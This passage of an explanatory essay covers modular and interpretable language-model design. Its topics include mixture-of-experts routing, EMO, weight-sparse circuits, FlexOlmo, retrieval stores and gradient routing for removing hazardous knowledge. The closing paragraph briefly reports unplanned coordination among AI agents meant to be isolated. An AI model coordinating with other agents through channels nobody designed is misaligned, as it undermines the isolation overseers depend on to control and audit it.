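Critics who find this unsatisfactory might prefer to build AI from something easier to read. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that they are unlikely to find it because general intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, connected units. Its evidence is that evolution and decades of engineering have produced no other kind. The grids of numbers in today's models are a relatively convenient version of such a system because researchers can read and copy every weight, which would be far harder in a brain or an analogue device.

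The author then attributes the remaining difficulty to the subject matter. People write about an enormous range of real and imaginary things, and a model has to represent that range to predict their writing well. The author predicts that any other kind of model that predicted text as well as a transformer would also be hard to interpret at first.

Some of a model's complexity comes from how much it knows. A dictionary with 30 million features still fails to capture everything in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and many of those features stand for ordinary things such as Texas, rabbits or basketball. A model without superposition would still need to represent these things, and no architecture could fit human knowledge into a few pages of readable code.

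But the argument confuses how much a model contains with how it is arranged. A library with ten million books is complex however the books are shelved, but a good catalogue lets someone find one book and replace it. Superposition comes partly from a shortage of dimensions, and connections between unrelated features add clutter that has nothing to do with the meaning of the text. The two skull networks show, in a small example, that the task alone doesn't determine how tangled the solution is. Models that look up facts in an outside collection, which Bommasani and colleagues praised, also show that developers can move some of the complexity somewhere people can read and edit it.

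The historical argument is suggestive but limited, because evolution had no reason to favour brains that other animals could inspect, and most engineers have cared more about performance than legibility. The author concedes that the historical record isn't proof. A reader who later reviewed the essay counts Anthropic's extraction of features from another Claude model as support, but that result shows only that today's models have some internal order. Other designs might have more.

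The essay's prediction is hard to refute because it allows any amount of improvement after the initial difficulty. A more useful test would be to train models on the same text to the same loss under different internal constraints, such as forcing some to be sparse, and then measure how much work it takes to find, change and remove the same function in each.

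## Mixture-of-experts and other sparse models

Sparsity is one such constraint, and many large language models already have a form of it. A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights for each token, which looks like a step toward separate parts. Xiao and colleagues, who call modules "bricks", wrote that each expert in these models functions as a "distinct and specialized brick". Whether that is true depends on which tokens the router learns to send to each expert.

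### One routing step

In each layer, a mixture of experts replaces the usual block of neurons with many smaller blocks, the experts. Attention stays as it was, and every token still passes through it. The output of the experts for one token is

y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here x is the list of numbers representing the token, Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that expert.

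The router multiplies x by a grid of learned weights to get one score per expert. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and keeps the top two. It raises e to the power of each of these two scores, which gives 7.39 and 2.72, then divides each by their total. The weights are therefore about 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x). The other two experts do nothing for this token. (Some models calculate the weights over all four experts before dropping two, which would give 0.61 and 0.22.)

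OLMoE, an open model from 2024, saves computation by using only about 1 billion of its roughly 7 billion weights for each token. It still needs all 7 billion in memory, because the next token may go to different experts.

### Why load balancing can scatter a subject

Without some correction, training tends to settle on a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Many developers prevent this by adding a load-balancing penalty to the loss:

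penalty = n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and each token sent to one of them, an even split gives a penalty of 1, while sending every token to the same expert with probability 1 gives a penalty of 4.

The trouble comes from the set of tokens over which developers calculate the penalty. Suppose experts 1 and 2 handle all the mathematics and experts 3 and 4 all the fiction. Over a large batch with equal amounts of each, every expert gets a quarter of the tokens and the penalty is 1. But over a small batch containing only mathematics, experts 1 and 2 each get half the tokens and the penalty rises to 2. Training then pushes some of the mathematics toward experts 3 and 4.

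Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They treat each token's x as the sum of a part shared by all tokens in the batch and a part specific to that token. Under a simplified version of the penalty, the router does best when the shared part raises every expert's score equally and so doesn't affect which experts are chosen. If a whole batch is about mathematics, the subject belongs to the shared part, and the router learns to ignore it.

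They suggest this may explain why, in an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, balancing over small batches produced a model that used the same experts for every topic. They also found signs of the effect in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI trained with such a penalty, but not in models that balance the load without one. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

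### Word forms or subjects

An expert might specialise in a kind of word, such as prepositions, or in a subject, such as law. The difference matters for modularity because nearly every English text contains prepositions. A developer couldn't drop the preposition expert to make a smaller model for legal work, and dropping it wouldn't help remove legal knowledge.

Early evidence suggested that experts specialize mostly in kinds of word. Mistral AI's Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Its developers expected to see experts for particular subjects and were surprised to find no obvious pattern. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that the model used its experts in very similar proportions for physics-style papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and that only a set of mathematics problems differed slightly. However, tokens that indent computer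 code always went to the same experts. Mixtral may be unusual, since Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that its experts began as copies of parts of an already trained dense model.

Both sides of the debate cite OLMoE. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) cites its developers' finding that the same token often goes to the same expert whatever the context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite the developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 for evidence that texts on different subjects use markedly different experts. Both findings can be true, because texts on different subjects contain different words. A medical article has more tokens like "-itis" than a recipe does, so an expert that handles those tokens will appear to specialize in medicine.

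Context also affects the choice of experts more in some layers than in others. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into computer code, gpt-oss-20b used largely the same experts for both in the first layer, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. This makes sense, because by then attention has added information about the rest of the text. They conclude that the router merely reflects how the model represents tokens, so understanding the experts is at least as hard as understanding those representations.

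### Small jobs, and several of them

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, think that both sides of the debate chose the wrong categories. They had a language model describe each of several hundred experts from the 20 passages on which the expert's output was largest. A second language model then used the description to tell passages on which the expert was active from passages on which other experts were. It did this well for most experts. Many of the descriptions were of narrow tasks:

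- completing chemical and biological word endings, such as "-ase";
- continuing a phrase after "and", as in "boots and the like";
- continuing patents and other legal documents;
- closing brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics;
- expanding abbreviations from role-playing games, such as "DR" for "Damage Reduction".

They also report that single neurons are easier to interpret in mixtures of experts than in dense models. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as a part of speech, from one neuron's output. OLMoE did better than a dense model from the same developers that uses seven times as many weights per token. But the method favours mixtures of experts. For each concept, it takes the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives a mixture of experts more candidates, and it tests each expert only on tokens the router has sent to it.

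The causal test is also less convincing than it looks. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, Herbst and colleagues wrote sentences that should activate the expert and checked how much it contributed to a predicted word. It was usually among the top eight contributors, but OLMoE uses only eight experts per layer for each token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose it. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an expert picked at random from OLMoE's 64.

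A description based only on the inputs that activate an expert most strongly could also miss most of what it does. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) instead identified the 20 features that best predict when the router will choose each expert, then sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one coherent subject, its 20 features would fall into a single group. On average, they fell into 10.8 groups in one late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in one late layer of gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 expected from random assignment.

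A typical expert has some coherence but also covers many unrelated topics. Lasy and colleagues suggest that this is efficient because a passage is rarely about both tax law and knitting, so one expert can store what it needs for each with little interference, much as a layer can store many features in superposition. Their written explanations of experts, which combine several features, predicted routing in gpt-oss-20b with a score of 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Explanations based on which tokens an expert receives scored 0.30.

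*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to reconcile these results. It scores each neuron inside the experts by how much it adds to its layer's output, taking the router's weight into account, and then selects the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text, including mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code.

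Across six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74% of their selected neurons. Samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24%, still more than the 6.25% expected by chance. Neurons selected for only one kind of text were concentrated in a minority of experts, and the router tended to send that kind of text to those experts. But the same experts also held neurons for other kinds. Subjects seem to have their own neurons, but individual experts don't correspond to individual subjects.

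### EMO and the shared pool

If load balancing and token-by-token routing scatter a subject across experts, a different training rule might keep it together. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that routers that choose once for a whole text tend to group experts by topic. Other designs, such as FlexOlmo, assign experts to subjects people choose in advance. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses document boundaries as a rough guide to subject, with the aim of forming the groups without labels.

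During training, all the tokens in a document have to choose their experts from one shared pool. The router first calculates its usual probabilities for every token, averages them over the document, and puts the experts with the highest averages in the pool. Here is an invented document of three tokens, with a pool of two experts and one choice per token:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
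|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second token | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Third token | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool, so the third token has to use expert 2 instead of expert 4. Over many documents, this restriction favours groups of experts that can handle everything in a given kind of text, including its prepositions.

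Two details made this work. The team calculated the load-balancing penalty over many documents, so that the experts share the work evenly overall while each document uses only a few. Balancing over small batches, as in OLMoE, made training unstable. The team also chose the pool size at random for each document. In a smaller experiment, a model trained only with pools of 32 did well with 32 experts but scored 33.6% on MMLU with all 128, compared with 38.1% for a model trained with varied pool sizes.

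EMO has 14 billion weights and uses 1 billion for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, one of them always active, and each token uses eight. The team trained EMO on 1 trillion tokens from the OLMoE collection, plus a final 50 billion. They also trained a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture on the same data.

The full models score similarly, but the paper's claim that EMO matches the standard model is slightly generous. EMO scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU but 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of tests. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it scored 12.0%, against 13.9% for the standard model.

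The difference appears when most of the experts are gone. For each subject, the team ran some example questions through the model, kept the experts the router favoured in each layer, and discarded the others. EMO's scores, without further training, were:

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
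| 32 | 41.4% | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 14.7% | 6.9% |

Averaged over the subjects in the two exam tests, EMO lost about 1 point when it kept only a quarter of its experts and 3 points when it kept an eighth. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a 15-point loss there would leave the standard model barely above chance. In one maths problem, Harry slept for 9 hours and James for two-thirds as long, and the models had to find how much longer Harry slept. With eight experts per layer, EMO correctly answered 3, while the standard model repeated "2005".

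A few examples were enough to choose the experts, and the standard model still performed poorly with a more elaborate selection method. In smaller training runs, EMO's 32-expert subsets did at least as well as a 32-expert model trained from scratch.

To see what the experts had learned, the team grouped tokens by how the router treated them. In the standard model, the groups included prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In EMO, they included health and wellness, US politics and elections, and reviews of films and books, and most tokens from a document fell into the same group. A language model named these groups, but a comparison using 24 subject labels from another project gave similar results. EMO's router sent different subjects to much more distinct sets of experts than the standard model's did, especially in later layers. Early layers showed little division by subject in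 either model.

### What EMO's subsets leave open

The small subsets only work well for tasks with a recognisable subject. MMLU and MMLU-Pro both have a category called "other" for topics that fit nowhere else. In the smaller training runs, EMO's subsets of 8 and 32 experts did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch. The team leaves the category out of its averages because it isn't a specific task. That is fair for a test of specialised use, but it makes the averages weak evidence of how the subsets handle general requests, which often mix several subjects.

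These experiments also cover only half of the removal test. They show that a developer can keep the experts for mathematics and discard most of the others with little damage to mathematics. They don't show that removing the experts for one subject would leave the rest of the model intact, or that it would remove the model's knowledge of that subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off experts for gambling or hazardous biology, but don't test it. Attention and the shared expert would remain, and might hold some of that knowledge.

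In a first result on the change test, the team fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts separately and put it back in the full model. The full model then did better than before, but not as well as the subset alone. To pass the test, the full model would also have to keep its scores on unrelated subjects, but the paper doesn't report those scores.

It may be possible to add some of this modularity to an existing model. The team took the standard model after 1 trillion tokens of training and used the shared pools only for the final 50 billion. With 32 experts kept, it scored 38.8% on MMLU, below EMO's 41.4% but well above the standard model. Nobody knows yet whether the method works as well at the scale of leading models, which are many times larger than EMO.

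### Models whose weights are mostly zero

Dividing a model into experts doesn't make each expert simpler inside. Almost all of an expert's weights are nonzero, so each of its neurons still has many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of a model's connections. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. The models started dense, and the team gradually reduced the number of weights it kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

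The team looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connected parts that can do a particular task. It wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, it froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average activity while keeping the loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model equally good at predicting code.

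The quotation circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. Later in the text, an attention head finds the position the first neuron marked and copies what the second one recorded.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the average is high enough for a list inside another list. This average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. The team predicted that the model would therefore close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is better evidence of understanding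 a circuit than giving a plausible description of it.

The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in a small dense Pythia model.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability. With the total number of weights fixed, sparser models had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Larger models did better on both measures, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

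The clearest examples come from the easiest cases. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day studying each one closely. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. For the bracket circuit, the connections number in the hundreds. More complex tasks still involved parts that did several jobs.

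One way to avoid the cost is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. The team trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activity and that of an existing dense model. When the team changed the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about punctuation at the end of a line of code.

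### Which tests each design passes

| Design | Inspection | Change | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixture of experts | Partly | Little evidence | Fails for whole subjects |
| EMO | Partly, by groups of experts | Promising, but side effects unknown | Passes for keeping a subject, untested for deleting one |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Passes for a few simple tasks | Promising for simple tasks | Circuits work alone, but side effects unknown |

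Standard mixtures of experts partly pass the inspection test because people can describe much of what many experts do, though the description is often a list of unrelated topics. On the change test, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that researchers can steer a model through its experts. But these experts are tiny, each built from the same kind of rank-1 matrix that caused emergent misalignment in the fine-tuning experiments, so the result may not carry over to ordinary experts.

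Standard models fail on removal because they don't separate subjects, but they do have parts they can spare. Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons from the experts of six models, and the models kept 91 to 98% of their original performance on average. They kept the neurons that were most important across all the kinds of text they had sampled, so their method makes a model smaller but doesn't make it modular.

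Gao and colleagues showed that a circuit in a weight-sparse model can do its task when the rest of the model is frozen, and that the model does much worse at the task when they delete the circuit. The effect of deletion on other tasks is less clear, since the circuit's parts also have connections that the circuit doesn't use.

EMO and the weight-sparse models give some support to critics who expect modular design to make models understandable, but the standard mixture of experts gives little. Separating EMO's experts by subject lowers scores on the full-model tests by at most about two points, but it doesn't show how an expert does its work. Weight sparsity can show that in detail, but so far only in very small models that need a lot of compute for what they can do. Gao and colleagues hope to combine the two approaches by building mixtures of experts from weight-sparse parts.

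## Modules trained apart and systems built from parts

EMO's experts learn together in one training run, with access to all the data. A stricter kind of modular design trains each part separately and joins the parts afterwards. A hospital and a newspaper could then each improve a shared model without handing over their archives, and either could later withdraw its part.

### How FlexOlmo joins separate experts

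Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a mixture of experts this way, in four steps:

1. A developer trains an ordinary dense model on public text. Theirs has 7 billion weights and learned from 1 trillion tokens of web pages.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and replaces every block of neurons with two experts, both identical to the original block at first.
3. The owner freezes one expert and all the attention weights, then trains the other expert on private data (50 billion tokens in the experiments).
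4. The developer collects the new experts and places them beside the public one in a single model.

In step 3, the new expert learns to work alongside the frozen public one. Every owner uses the same public expert, so experts from different owners should also work together, even though nobody has trained them together.

The router is harder to build without joint training. In FlexOlmo, each expert brings its own row of router weights, r, and its score for a token x is

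score = r · x + b

The row starts as an average summary of the owner's documents, and training then adjusts it. The number b is a small penalty on each new expert's score, needed because training compared that score only with the public expert's. Suppose a token from a news story scores 1.0 for the public expert, 1.3 for the news expert and 1.1 for the code expert. With a penalty of 0.2 on the two private experts, the scores become 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and the code expert no longer outranks the public one. The developer can also tune the router briefly on public text that resembles each private collection.

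To withdraw an expert, the developer deletes its blocks and its row in the router. No other expert has learned from that owner's data.

### The price of training apart

The main comparison used public text plus collections of mathematics, code and educational writing. These are average scores over 24 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 42.5 |
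| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Single mixture of experts, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Single mixture of experts, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points below the single model trained on all the data, which used twice as much computation. With equal computation, FlexOlmo scored slightly higher. The abstract claims a 41% improvement over the public model, but the averages here give about 30%.

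FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 but was weak at programming. It scored 17.3 on the coding tests, against 22.4 for the code expert alone and 27.0 for the single model trained on all the data. Joining the parts can also improve results. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, FlexOlmo scored 47.1, against 45.4 for the best individual expert.

Branch-Train-Merge is an older method that trains whole copies of a model on different data and averages their predictions, giving more weight to copies that predict the user's text well. If a mathematics model gives that text three times the probability that a code model does, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the two models then give a token an 80% and a 40% chance of coming next, its combined probability is 70%. A related method, BTX, puts the separately trained blocks into a mixture of experts but needs joint training on everyone's data afterwards.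 Shi and colleagues allowed only public data in that joint training, so BTX's average score of 40.0 may underrate the original method.

The removal test went well in a larger version with seven private collections, where deleting the news expert lowered scores on writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. But the guarantee covers only an owner's data, not the information in it, because public web pages may report the same events as the deleted newspaper articles.

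FlexOlmo takes more compute to run than the public model. Its larger version uses 20 billion of its 37 billion weights for each token, compared with 7 billion for the public model. Sharing an expert also carries some privacy risk. When Shi and colleagues tried to make models reproduce documents from the mathematics collection, they succeeded with 0.7% of the documents for FlexOlmo and 0.1% for a model not trained on the collection. People know what data each expert was trained on, but its internal workings are as hard to interpret as those of other experts.

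### Keeping facts in an outside store

Some knowledge can be kept outside a model's weights. Weijia Shi, first author on the FlexOlmo paper, makes a broader case for modules in a doctoral dissertation, *Breaking the Language Model Monolith* (2026). Shi calls current language models monolithic because developers train them on all available data and use them for everything. Shi's main complaints are that these models state falsehoods that developers can't correct without costly retraining, memorise sensitive text, and give data owners little control. This critique has a similar name to the soup critique but doesn't include the concern about sudden abilities.

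One of Shi's remedies, REPLUG, adds a searchable collection of documents to a model without changing any weights. It places each retrieved document in front of the user's text separately, runs the model on each version, and averages the predictions:

p(y) = w₁p(y | d₁) + w₂p(y | d₂) + …

Here y is a possible next token, each d is a document, and each w is that document's weight, which reflects how relevant the search tool rates it. Suppose someone asks when a museum closes. Using the current web page, which has a weight of 0.8, the model gives "six" a probability of 90%. Using an outdated page, which has a weight of 0.2, it gives "six" a probability of 10%. The combined probability is 74%, and it rises to 90% if the museum deletes the outdated page.

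REPLUG improved predictions for models in both the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. The text store does well on all three tests of a module, since people can read, edit or delete a passage without changing the rest of the system.

The model can still ignore the store. If its weights contain an older closing time, it may output that instead of the one in the document. Another method in the dissertation runs the model with and without the document, then boosts the tokens that the document made more likely. This made four families of models follow their documents more faithfully, including when the documents contradicted what the models had learned in training. However, deleting a passage from the store doesn't remove the same fact from the weights, and the model still depends on its shared weights to process what it retrieves.

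Removing knowledge from those weights after training is difficult. Shi reports that most of the eight methods tested removed memorised text but failed to protect privacy or made the model less useful. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that current methods fail when someone who wants the knowledge back trains the model for just a few more steps.

### Sending training updates to chosen weights

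Gradient routing prepares for the removal before training starts. For every weight, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the weight to lower the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by a mask that depends on the training text. In simplified form:

change in weight = −(step size) × mask × gradient

A mask of 1 leaves the update unchanged, and a mask of 0 blocks it. If updates from virology text can reach only 80 chosen neurons in a layer, those neurons should learn most of the virology, and the developer can delete them after training.

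Routing updates can have some effect even when the labels are incomplete. In one experiment, the team routed updates for the single token "California" to one number in a model's internal activity. After training, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were among the tokens most closely aligned with that number. The team calls this absorption. Once a part of the network has become useful for a subject, it also helps to predict related unlabelled text, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the subject again.

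The team then tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights by routing 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". The table gives the loss on biology text relevant to weapons and on ordinary educational web pages. The last column follows a little more training on web pages and then on two examples of the biology text:

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After more training |
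|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| Web pages | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

The deletion alone raised the loss on ordinary text even more than the loss on biology. Further training reversed most of both increases. With the remaining increase of 0.18 on biology, the model typically gives the right token about 17% less probability than before. That is far too small a change to indicate that the model has lost its knowledge of virology, though Cloud and colleagues call these results striking.

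A smaller test on children's stories compared gradient routing with filtering, which means training a new model without the labelled stories. Gradient routing removed more than filtering when only some of the unwanted stories were labelled, but filtering was the most robust method when all of them were. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as the team routed more data.

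### Later versions with cleaner removal

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer for the unwanted subject. They trained the model under three rules:

- On text labelled as unwanted, the whole network predicts, but only the reserved weights change.
- On some of the other text, training switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
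- On everything else, all the weights predict and learn as usual.

They first tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. When the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the weights that remained after the removal had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leak of 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

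The harder test was to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. At the same loss on other subjects, the resulting model had a higher loss on biology than models trained without the biology articles. One likely reason is that articles on medicine and chemistry also contain some biology, and the reserved weights absorbed part of it.

The removal was also hard to reverse. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain the level of an ordinary model, as much as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles. A model that had unlearned biology after training needed only 13 million. The method slightly raised the loss on general subjects, as if 5 or 6% of the computation had been wasted. Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, because their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.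 They also expect that a user could restore some of the missing knowledge by supplying it in a prompt.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small set of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. They trained a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its subject, and performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

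Four modules can be switched on or off in 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Filtering the data for each combination instead would take 16 training runs. With all four modules on, the model was as good at virology as with only the virology module on. Combining LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, made them worse in every subject.

GRAM continued to match filtering as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap in performance between the subjects it kept and those it removed widened. But this gap is measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size. What matters to someone worried about weapons is a model's absolute ability, and the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the removed subjects.

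GRAM's developers haven't yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, isn't sure it will ever use the method in its products. A newer study, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), applies gradient routing to fine-tuning in models with up to 32 billion weights, a more realistic size, but doesn't train a model of that size from scratch.

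### Why merging can fail

FlexOlmo and GRAM decide how the parts will fit together before training the parts. Without such a plan, specialised models can drift too far apart to combine. Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on mathematics and another on code. They then averaged the outputs of matching layers:

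merged output = αA(x) + (1 − α)B(x)

A and B are the two specialised blocks, and α sets the balance between them. Researchers tested the merged model on writing code to solve mathematical problems. Merging helped at first, but after a certain point the merged model got worse even though each specialist was still improving at its own subject.

For example, suppose the original model represents "this is a quantity" as an arrow of length 1. If fine-tuning turns the arrow 60 degrees one way in the mathematics model and 60 degrees the other way in the code model, the average of the two arrows has a length of only 0.5. If each turns 90 degrees, the arrows cancel.

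Pari and colleagues found that routers did better than fixed averages, and that letting a router choose blocks from neighbouring layers helped further, though the gains then levelled off. Adding some text like GPT-2's original training data to the fine-tuning didn't improve merging. They conclude that current methods can't combine specialised models effectively, and suggest that models should exchange well-defined inputs and outputs, as people do with language.

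FlexOlmo is a later and larger test of this conclusion. A version without the coordinated training averaged 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9, which supports the conclusion. The full method did much better, so drift seems avoidable if developers train each part alongside one that stays fixed. Pari and colleagues had also frozen the attention weights, which suggests that sharing those weights isn't enough to prevent drift.

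If modules work together only because they all started from the same model and were trained alongside the same frozen expert, developers cannot combine arbitrary modules, which weakens one attraction of modular design. Replacing the shared base would probably mean retraining every module.

### One network and more computation

Other critics doubt that the separation is necessary. Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021) show in *One Network Fits All?* that a single network can learn many unrelated tasks from one combined dataset if the input indicates clearly enough which task it belongs to. They prove this for simple two-layer networks and support it with experiments. They also find that combining many easy tasks can require more training examples than learning them separately. They don't address whether people can later remove one task from the network.

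Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* makes a broader argument from the history of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped in the short term, but general methods that could use more computation eventually performed better. On this view, a larger and simpler model will outperform carefully designed modules.

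The objection is strong against systems like IBM's Watson, which Marcus and Davis admired for combining many specialised techniques. It has less force against FlexOlmo and gradient routing, because their designers choose only where the network stores what it learns, not how a module does mathematics or virology, and the learning is as general as before. GRAM's general performance stayed close to an ordinary model's up to 5 billion weights, so there is no sign yet of a penalty that grows with scale. Nobody has tested this on models as large as those leading companies sell.

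Sutton's argument is also about performance, but a hospital that must be able to withdraw its data might reasonably accept a model that scores 3.7 points lower.

### Choosing among many parts

Even if every module works perfectly, the system has to choose which one to use. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Xiaoxiao Li (2026) tested this choice in systems where a language model picks from a list of skills. A skill is a short description, such as "calculate the sum of the given numbers", with instructions for carrying it out.

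Li first compared teams of three or four cooperating agents with a single model that had the same roles written into its prompt as skills. Accuracy was similar (92% and 94% on school maths problems), but the single model used about half as many tokens.

The trouble came with longer lists. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini chose the right skill more than 90% of the time from lists of up to 20, but only about 20% of the time from 200. Li fitted a curve to the results:

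accuracy = α / (1 + (S/κ)^γ)

Here S is the number of skills, α is the accuracy on short lists, κ is the list length at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. With values close to Li's (α = 0.97, κ = 92 and γ = 1.7), the formula gives:

| Skills in the list | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 50 | 72% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 200 | 20% |

Li describes this as a phase transition, but the fitted curve falls gradually. Someone who had measured accuracy up to 100 skills could probably have predicted problems at 200.

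Similarity between skills matters as well as their number. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. Li then added one lookalike for each skill, such as computing an average alongside computing a sum, and accuracy fell by 7 to 30 percentage points. With two lookalikes for each skill, it fell by 17 to 63 points.

A system of predictable parts can therefore be unpredictable as a whole. Adding the skill for averages doesn't alter the skill for sums, which would still pass any test its developers ran on it alone. But the system now answers some requests for sums wrongly, because the selector, the only part the two skills share, chooses the wrong skill for them. Errors can also build up when a task needs several choices, as they do over the tokens of a long answer.

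Accuracy on long lists rose when the model first chose a group of skills and then a skill within it, from about 45% to about 84% for GPT-4o mini and from about 63% to 72% for GPT-4o. Some of the errors may have been harmless, because Li counted "Compute Total" as wrong when the expected choice was "Calculate Sum". The skills were also artificial, and both models are now old. Newer models may choose accurately from longer lists, and GPT-4o was already better than GPT-4o mini at telling similar skills apart.

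Parts can also interact through channels nobody designed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes unplanned coordination among AI agents that were supposedly isolated from each other, although the case doesn't separate the effect of modularity from other factors.
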